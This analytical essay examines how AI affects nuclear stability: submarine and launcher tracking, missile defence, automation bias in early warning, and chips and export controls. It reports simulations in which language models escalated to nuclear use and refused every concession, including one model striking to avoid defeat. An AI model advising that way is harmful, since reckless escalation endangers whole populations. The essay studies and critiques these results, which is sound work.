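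The interceptors do not exist yet. By May 2026 the Space Force had chosen 12 companies to develop prototypes under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. MeriTalk reported that it was unclear whether the final system would include interceptors in orbit. The administration planned to spend $79 billion on Golden Dome over five years, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

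Physics limits missile defense as much as money does. The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it can release decoys, but they burn for only three to five minutes. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) found that this burn time largely determines how many interceptors a constellation needs, so a rival that built faster-burning missiles would force the United States to buy more. Stein, Lewis and Lair estimate that a constellation would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, and they think Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

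Once a missile's engines stop, the defender has more time but must pick out the warheads among the decoys. Two MIT researchers argue in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026) that decoys make interception at this stage highly unlikely, wherever the interceptors are. Pattern-recognition software could help, but it needs reliable data on what the enemy's decoys look like. A rival can hide its decoys until a war, or run misleading missile tests to spoil the data. Russia and China are also developing nuclear glide vehicles that fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, too low for the American interceptors that work in space.

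Missile defence is more useful against a small country. Fetter and Sankaran think interceptors might be able to catch North Korean missiles while their engines are burning, because the country is small enough for the interceptors to get close. They know of no workable plan for catching missiles this early when they are launched from deep inside Russia or China.

### What a few survivors could do

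High success rates against single weapons add up to a much lower chance of destroying them all. The table shows the attacker's chance of tracking every target if it tracks each one independently:

| Targets | 95% chance of tracking each | 99% chance of tracking each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 submarine | 95% | 99% |
| 5 submarines | 77% | 95% |
| 10 submarines | 60% | 90% |
| 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers | 0.4% | 33% |

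If one missed submarine fires 200 warheads and the defence stops 90 per cent of them, 20 get through. If it stops 99 per cent, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is still 87 per cent. To have an even chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each one.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely if one AI system analyses all the data. Suppose the software has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about every submarine at once, perhaps because the submarines' owner has deceived it, and otherwise tracks them all. It still misses half a submarine on average, but the attacker's chance of tracking all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, all ten survive with up to 2,000 warheads, of which up to 200 would get through the 90 per cent defence.

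Shared failures therefore make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make a failed strike much worse and the odds harder to estimate. An analyst can estimate the rate of independent errors by testing the software on many submarines, but tests will not reveal a deception that the enemy has never used. A general's 95 per cent confidence may reflect how well the software did against an enemy that was not yet trying to fool it.

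The defender can suffer shared failures too. Ten submarines of the same class may all have the same noisy pump, and a hundred launchers may all use the same radio. An AI system that discovered such a weakness could expose every weapon that shares it. Adding different kinds of weapons protects an arsenal better than adding more of the same kind, because a flaw in the submarines is unlikely to affect the launchers.

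The United States is the hardest country to disarm because it has the quietest submarines, the most ocean to hide them in, hundreds of silos, and bombers. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, but its submarines patrol smaller areas. China has fewer submarines. Stefanick's example assumes that five of about eight are at sea, but there might be far fewer in peacetime. If only one is at sea, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of tracking it has the same chance of locating the whole fleet, because satellites can see the rest in port. If the attacker destroyed them all, China would depend on its truck-mounted missiles and on launching its silo missiles in time.

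A smaller nuclear power may have only one or two of these protections. North Korea has little territory to hide its launchers in and few missiles for overwhelming a defence. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in tracking them would threaten its whole deterrent, while Russia would still have its missiles in silos and on trucks.

### Evidence that would change the picture

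Several developments would show that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy:

- **Blind trials at sea.** A navy could ask its searchers to find its own missile submarines, running deep and slow, without telling them where to look. If they kept track of every boat for weeks with few false alarms, Stefanick's forecast would be in serious trouble. A single detection would mean much less.
- **Tracking launchers that are trying to hide.** An army could test its satellites and software against its own trucks, with a separate team free to use nets, decoys and disguises. The important result is the longest time that the searchers lose a truck, because a truck that disappears for half an hour may be out of reach.
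- **Missiles that change course on command.** Flight tests of nuclear missiles that accept new targets after launch would remove one of the main protections of mobile launchers. Rivals would probably be able to observe such tests.
- **Attacks on a copy of a command network.** Governments could set their best AI models against a full replica, including the parts that are cut off from the internet. If the models could delay or block a launch order repeatedly, after the defenders had repaired the first flaws, isolation would be giving less protection than its owners believe.
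- **Real prices and tests for interceptors.** Production contracts would show whether an interceptor in orbit costs closer to $23 million or $200,000. Tests would have to include many missiles at once and decoys that the defenders had not seen before.
- **Faster research on sensors.** Pruet and colleagues list the effect of AI on military science among the main unknowns. If AI began to produce years of progress in undersea sensing within months, forecasts based on today's equipment would quickly lose their value.

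Governments would keep most of these results secret, but their responses would be harder to hide. If the US Navy began escorting its missile submarines or keeping them close to home, as Russia does, outsiders could infer that it no longer trusted the ocean to hide them.

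## Whether AI makes crises more likely to escalate

Well-hidden submarines discourage a planned first strike, but they cannot stop a government from starting a nuclear war by mistake. The risk of such a mistake depends on what officers and leaders believe during a crisis and how long they have to check it. AI could shorten decision time, give advice that people trust too much, or speed up conventional war until a government fears for its nuclear forces. It could also give leaders better information sooner, which would make mistakes less likely.

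### Haste, trust and fear

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that speed also affects the quality of decisions, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People in a hurry rely more on intuition, and a leader with a few minutes to decide may accept the first explanation that appears on a screen.

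Haste makes automation bias, or over-trust in machines, more dangerous. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other indicators, which were always right, contradicted it.

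Nuclear warning is an especially hard case because developers have no records of real nuclear attacks and have to train their software on simulated ones. The officers who use the software will never have seen it detect a real attack, so they can't learn from experience how far to trust it.

More reliable software can increase the danger if officers trust it too much. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year, and the officers on duty mistake 1 per cent of false alarms for real attacks. Leaders then receive a false report about once every 100 years. If a new system produces only one false alarm every ten years, but the officers trust it so much that they pass on 20 per cent of false alarms to leaders, leaders receive a false report about once every 50 years, twice as often as before.

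A fast conventional war could escalate even if every machine worked perfectly. If AI helps an attacker destroy radars, bunkers and missile launchers within hours, the victim may think it has to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. It might prepare for this in peacetime by adopting launch on warning or authorising commanders in advance to fire. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share radars and communications, because an attack meant for one also damages the other.

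Horowitz counters that nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is more reassuring for the United States, whose nuclear-armed submarines could survive even if its army were defeated, than for North Korea, whose launchers are within range of conventional missiles.

### The 1983 false alarm and Perimeter

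In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He stopped the false alarm at the first step, when the most time remained. If he had reported an attack, war would still not have been certain, because his superiors would have had to believe the report.

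Oko, the Soviet early-warning system whose false alarm Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, did not use machine learning. Horowitz worries that a military with more impressive software might abolish Petrov's job or give it to someone who no longer thinks to question the system. Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons do little to prevent the second outcome, because an officer can be present and still defer to the software.

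The Soviet Union also tried to automate part of its response to a nuclear attack. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would detect signs of an attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

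An automated system that can retaliate when it loses contact with the leadership could calm a crisis or make it worse. A leader who expects retaliation to follow in any case has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But if the system mistook something else for an attack while its links to the leadership were down, it could start a war that no leader had ordered.

### Horowitz's theory of trust

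Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to move through three stages. At first people expect more than the technology can deliver, so they rely on systems that are not ready. Accidents and disappointments then lead people to trust the technology less than its performance warrants, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, a stage he calls calibration.

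Too little trust in a technology can also do harm. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones that were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a nuclear crisis, an officer who distrusted good software might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. For missile warning, though, Horowitz thinks slightly too much distrust may be a useful safeguard. He thinks the risk is greatest when people are so enthusiastic about an algorithm that they deploy it while it still has serious safety problems.

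A state's willingness to risk automating its nuclear forces probably depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from automation. The US Air Force planned its B-21 bomber with a crew, and the general in charge of its nuclear forces said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop". Russia, which has weaker conventional forces and relies more on nuclear weapons, has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be even more tempted to automate. Autocrats have a further motive, because automation makes them less reliant on soldiers who might join a coup.

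These examples fit the theory, but there are few of them, and Horowitz accepts that it is too early for a strong empirical claim. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. Calibration also requires people to get used to a particular system. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, officers may have to start learning again before they have discovered the last model's faults.

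The theory also implies a vicious circle. If a rival's AI makes a state doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, that state becomes more willing to put unreliable AI into its own nuclear forces, so the governments most afraid of losing that ability would be running the riskiest systems.

### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them play against one another as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

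In every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from an escalation ladder of 30 actions, which they saw only as verbal descriptions, without the scores:

| Type of action | Number of options | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Pull back from advanced positions |
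| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 3 | 450 to 725 | Hit a military target with a tactical weapon |
| Threats against cities | 2 | 850 and 950 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
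| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the start, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, its median highest score was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with one, the median was 900, and it won six of eight. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical strike and won. Claude won less often with a deadline, taking two of six games compared with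 all six without one.

The deadline games also had more alarming plots. In one, each side was told that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat would mean the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

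The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory shifted towards whichever side took the higher-scoring action, and a large enough lead ended the game. Mutual destruction followed only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win outright. The games had no real equivalent of a secure second strike, which exists to prevent such a win. Concessions usually meant losing territory, so it is less surprising that the models avoided them.

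Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, but in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and a random "accident" raised it to all-out war. Payne included these accidents to imitate the confusion of war, and they could move an action one to three steps up the escalation ladder but never down. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals treat the resulting actions as the models' choices. The objection is fair, particularly to Payne's description of GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out nuclear war.

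### What the 95 per cent figure means

Reports of the experiment differ on whether 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear use or only nuclear threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats in its opening sentence, then quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. The paper contains both claims. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games (20 out of 21). In 95 per cent, at least one side also took an action that scored 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

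That label is slightly too broad, because the threats against cities score 850 and 950 and so count as "use". Payne reports three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these were in three separate games and no strike followed, 17 of the 21 games still included a nuclear strike. The share of games with a strike was therefore probably between 81 and 95 per cent, and some of those strikes may have been accidents. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne writes that tactical weapons were deployed in "almost all games".

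Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75 per cent, which seems to be an average across players. Claude crossed the 450 line in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent, which averages 76 per cent. The share of games in which at least one player crossed the line is higher, because each game had two players.

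Nuclear use also looks more common when counted by game than by decision. According to the LessWrong critique, no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 per cent of its actions. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include it at least once. The count by game is more useful for a real crisis, since a single strike could start a nuclear war.

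### Later tests of language models

Two studies from August 2026 used other methods to examine the same tendencies. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models faced no opponent or scoring system and made only one decision at a time.

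The gap between the two experiments is smaller than it looks. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each of 31 independent decisions would lead to nuclear use in 47 per cent of games. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, because each side reacts to what the other has done.

The models' answers also varied between runs. The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A presidential adviser who asked once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although Jensen and colleagues note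 that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

Small changes of wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where a nuclear power was already winning against a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the English prompt included an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The prompt left out all moral considerations and made retaliation impossible, so these rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, but they show how much a model's advice can depend on details that officials may not think to check.

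The closest comparison with human players is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared them with players simulated by AI models. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. Those models are now several generations old, and nobody has yet published a human comparison for Payne's games or for the scenarios by Jensen and colleagues.

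### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They are not surprised that models escalate, given what models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Deterrence also depends on others believing that a government would use nuclear weapons, so governments exaggerate their willingness in public. A model trained on these texts learns the threats but not the doubts that governments keep private.

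Payne's games cannot predict what a president would do, but his concern is with the advice models give. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already help to shape discussions among human strategists. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* supports wider use, calling on the Department of War to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate.

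The effect of a biased AI adviser depends on how often people follow its advice. Suppose a leader acting alone would make a nuclear threat in 5 per cent of crises, and a model would recommend a threat in 20 per cent. If the leader defers to the model one time in ten, the rate of threats rises to 6.5 per cent, and if the leader defers half the time, it rises to 12.5 per cent. Payne measured model tendencies but not how often leaders defer to models, which automation bias would increase.

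The bias could also make escalation less likely. If American planners used a model to predict China's behaviour and it exaggerated China's readiness to escalate, some leaders would become more cautious, though others might decide to strike first.

### What armed forces do with AI now

Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that adding AI to nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department continues some work on nuclear uses of AI, such as protecting nuclear command networks against hackers, but it is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. In the United States, at least, AI is already making conventional war faster, but the danger of people trusting nuclear warning software too much is still in the future.

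The clearest example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. If ten teams had divided the work evenly, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners can prepare targets long before a war, so these figures do not measure how long anyone spent on a decision, but at that pace there was little time to check each target on the day.

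One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

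The suggested causes are compatible, since software that works from old data repeats the errors in it, and an officer in a hurry may not catch them. But outdated information has also killed people when AI was not involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an error that the US government blamed partly on old maps. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is a plausible but unproven case of automation bias.

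The war could not show whether such speed leads to nuclear escalation, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. A thousand strikes on China in a day could easily damage radars or command posts that its nuclear forces also use. Chinese leaders would then have to decide within hours whether the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal.

### How AI could slow a crisis down

Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an American president would have 14 minutes to decide how to respond to an ordinary long-range missile and two minutes for a hypersonic glide vehicle. Three extra minutes would add about a fifth to the first figure and more than double the second. AI cannot make radar detect missiles over the horizon, so to gain that time it would have to make satellite data reliable enough for a president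 to trust before radar detected anything.

Better warning would also mean fewer false alarms if officers stayed sceptical. If the officers in the earlier example passed on only 5 per cent of the new system's false alarms, leaders would receive a false report once in 200 years, half as often as with the old system. Horowitz adds that armed forces have strong reasons to be careful. They want systems that work, they test them, and they dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. Software might also prevent some of the mistakes people make when they are tired or angry.

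Language models do not always push towards war. In one of Payne's games, Claude received a report that a nuclear attack was imminent. It returned its forces to their starting positions, explaining that acting on flawed intelligence could trigger the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini, its opponent, then de-escalated too. Although Claude later escalated step by step and won, a president who received such a report would need that kind of pause.

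The LessWrong critique suggests letting AI veto a nuclear launch but never start one. This would protect against a rash leader or a false alarm. It would also give an enemy a new target, because anyone who could fool or hack the veto could prevent retaliation. A state that already doubted its second-strike capability would be unlikely to accept such a veto.

Extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning. A government with very good warning software might instead become more comfortable with launch on warning, and then a rare error would be more likely to start a war.

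### Experiments and records that would help

Experiments with people would provide the most useful evidence. Researchers could put experienced officers through a simulated crisis, give some of them advice from an AI system, and include a false alarm that a careful officer could detect. If the officers with AI advice caught it less often, and especially if short deadlines widened the gap, automation bias would be a serious danger in nuclear warning. Researchers could also vary how aggressive the AI's advice was and measure how much the officers' decisions changed.

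Researchers should rerun Payne's games with a version in which a side that launches an all-out attack suffers retaliation. They could also run the same scenario with and without a deadline, let accidents make an action less severe as well as more severe, and have human experts play the same roles. If models still refused every concession when escalation meant their own destruction, while the experts made some, Payne's finding would be much more worrying.

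For conventional war, the Pentagon's records from Iran could show how old the data on the Minab school was, how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected Maven's suggestions. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, because it could mean the software was excellent or that nobody was checking its suggestions. Investigators would have to compare it with the number of strikes that later turned out to be mistakes.

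Evidence about nuclear forces will be harder to get. If states began to adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority, and cited a rival's faster conventional weapons, the fear of losing nuclear forces would no longer be hypothetical. The most direct test of whether AI makes warning safer would be to compare records of false alarms before and after an army introduced it, but governments have strong reasons to keep those records secret.

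## Whether industrial capacity in AI becomes military power

People who fear that AI will expose submarines and rush decisions assume that some country will get much better military AI than its rivals. Many officials in Washington expect that country to be the United States, because it has the most chips. They argue that the country with more chips, data centres, electricity and frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most capable models) will gain a lasting strategic advantage.

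*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes an influential argument by Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI. Buchanan argued that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute. He held that compute gives the United States its most durable advantage, because few places make advanced chips and a government can control their export.

Even if the country with the most chips also had the best models, it might not gain a lasting strategic advantage. Rivals could copy its advances within a year, or its lead might not change who wins a war or backs down in a crisis.

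### What each country has

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips from the leading designer, 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100 equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 gigawatts | about 550 gigawatts |
| Forecast growth in electricity demand, 2026 | close to 2% | 5.5% |

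The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so not all of its output counts as American compute.

Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

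Huawei is most short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to a processor quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. It built many of its 2026 chips with foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

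China's strength is electricity. *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website CFi.CN, provides the capacity figures, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) provides the demand forecasts. In the state newspaper Global Times, Li's *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave" and suggests that it may decide the race.

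China has too few chips to use most of this advantage. If each H100 equivalent from Huawei drew three kilowatts, about twice what an H100 needs with its server and cooling, Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw about 2.6 gigawatts, or half of 1 per cent of the capacity China added in 2025. Much of that new capacity is solar and wind, which deliver their rated power only part of the time, but the margin is still very large. The United States has the opposite problem, since companies can build a data centre in a year or two but may wait much longer for a grid connection. Time suggests that China's energy could become critical if the country made many more chips or bought them from America.

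Both countries also depend on Taiwan. Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese company, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A war over the island could stop production for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such a shock as the United States, which already has far more chips installed.

### Export controls at the end of 2026

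The United States tries to protect its lead by restricting what China can buy. It began controlling exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world, with easy access for trusted allies, quotas for most other countries and a near-ban for adversaries. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would withdraw the wider controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, in return for a share of the revenue.

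Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of US-approved AI chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why. If each chip cost about $30,000, those sales came to about 80,000 chips. Their combined computing power would equal more than a third of what Huawei produces in an average quarter, but only about 1 per cent of what Nvidia produces.

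Two days later the Commerce Department's new rule on chips rented abroad took effect. The department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to close a loophole in the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres anywhere now need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Trade figures for Malaysia illustrate this risk. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China.

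In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the export controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Gupta and Reddie criticize Washington for never defining which military uses of AI it wanted to prevent. As a result, they argue, officials had no fixed standard for judging a sale, and security policy turned into bargaining over industrial interests. The reversals since January 2025 support their criticism. Controls that change every few months are unlikely to produce a lasting advantage, even if chips could provide one.

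### From chips to weapons

Industrial capacity in AI becomes military power only if compute produces better models, the models speed up research and planning, and armed forces turn the results into weapons they can use. Some of the advantage disappears at each step.

More compute produces better models, but the American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in compute equals about two years of growth, yet Chinese language models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference with efficient algorithms, and they can learn from published research. American companies also use much of their compute for purposes other than improving models, and Epoch AI thinks most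 of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. The rest of the American advantage is in quantity, because a country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

It is less clear what an army could do with all those copies. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million processors dedicated to AI. In a day, these could write several times as much text as all the books in history. But nobody had found a way to use output on that scale to change the foundations of national power. The models may not have been good enough, or people may not have learned how to use them, just as early factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and only later redesigned their factories around electricity. Models have improved a lot since February, so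 their quality has become a less convincing explanation.

Pruet and colleagues describe one way more compute could suddenly matter in war. Some operations contain traps, where an attractive move turns out badly only several decisions later. For example, a commander might send supplies through the nearest port and discover a week later that the enemy has cut the only road out. A planner who can look far enough ahead avoids the trap and can set traps for others. A model that judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time gets a ten-step plan entirely right about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent. A small improvement could therefore make some plans usable that used to be too risky. But commanders work with poor information about an enemy who is trying to mislead them, and extra compute does not reveal where the enemy's troops are.

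The last step, from research to weapons in service, is the slowest. A hypothetical weapon takes ten years to introduce: two for design, three for testing, and five for contracts, factories and training. If AI makes design ten times faster, the weapon still takes 8.2 years. Halving the time for the other stages, without any AI, would cut the total to six years. A country with modest compute and a quick procurement system could therefore field the weapon first. AI could help with the later stages too, but only if officials allow its use there.

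### Two ways to measure compute

Counting chips shows how much compute a country has but not how much of it the country could use in a war. Pruet and colleagues propose two better measures.

National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing useful output from AI models at a given quality. The unit could be tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The quality condition matters because a country could have huge capacity to run mediocre models but none to run a model good enough to plan a military campaign.

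Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. Most American compute belongs to companies that use it to serve their own customers. Before using it, the government would have to agree on terms with them, move classified data onto secure machines and connect the results to military networks.

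In a short war, this delay could matter more than the size of the lead. Suppose country A has ten times as much compute as country B but needs 90 days to mobilise it, while B needs five. After 30 days, B has been using its compute for 25 days and A has not started. A's total computing does not catch up with B's until about day 99, and a war over Taiwan might be decided before then. China might mobilise faster than the United States because its government has more power over its companies, although nobody has published a figure for either country. The Pentagon could shorten the American delay by reserving capacity and moving its data in peacetime. The January 2026 memorandum on AI already orders the military to share data and adopt commercial models.

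### Adoption before invention

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest historical case for this view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies. Japan overtook the United States in some electronics industries in the 1980s, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But American companies adopted computers more widely, partly because American universities trained many more people to work with them. In *Engines of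 Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to make a related argument about war. They expect AI to affect almost everything an army does, but slowly, and to favour countries whose civilian industries have already learned to use it.

If Ding is right, the size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to military power. Better indicators would be how many engineers can adapt a model for use in a logistics depot or a radar station, and whether their commanders let them. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading their use, so his theory does not necessarily imply that China has the advantage.

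But his cases unfolded over decades and concern economic growth more than fighting. AI could also spread faster than electricity did, because users can try it without rebuilding a factory and AI agents may do some of the installation. The sooner AI can adapt itself to an army's needs, the more an early lead in the best models would matter. Danzig's warning would still apply to whatever requires a human decision, such as changing a doctrine or trusting a machine's advice.

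### Small models in Ukraine

Gupta and Reddie argue that frontier compute is the wrong thing to watch, because many dangerous systems need very little of it. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even the smallest large language models have about a thousand times as many. The Ukrainian models run on the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer small enough for a drone and about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to identify the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Limits on the largest chips would do little to stop the use of such small models or of software trained on Zhousidun.

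Both examples involve recognising a known kind of object in an image, which small models do well. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as designing a new sensor or planning a campaign, where a lead in frontier models would be more useful. Large models may also help build small ones by labelling images and writing code.

Cheap software can still have a large military effect. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that automatic guidance could raise the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, mostly because the drone can continue after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent would increase the hits from 1,000 drones from 150 to 750, which would otherwise take 5,000 drones. A model that fits on a small circuit board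 would thus add as many hits as a fivefold increase in drone production, until the enemy found a way to deceive it.

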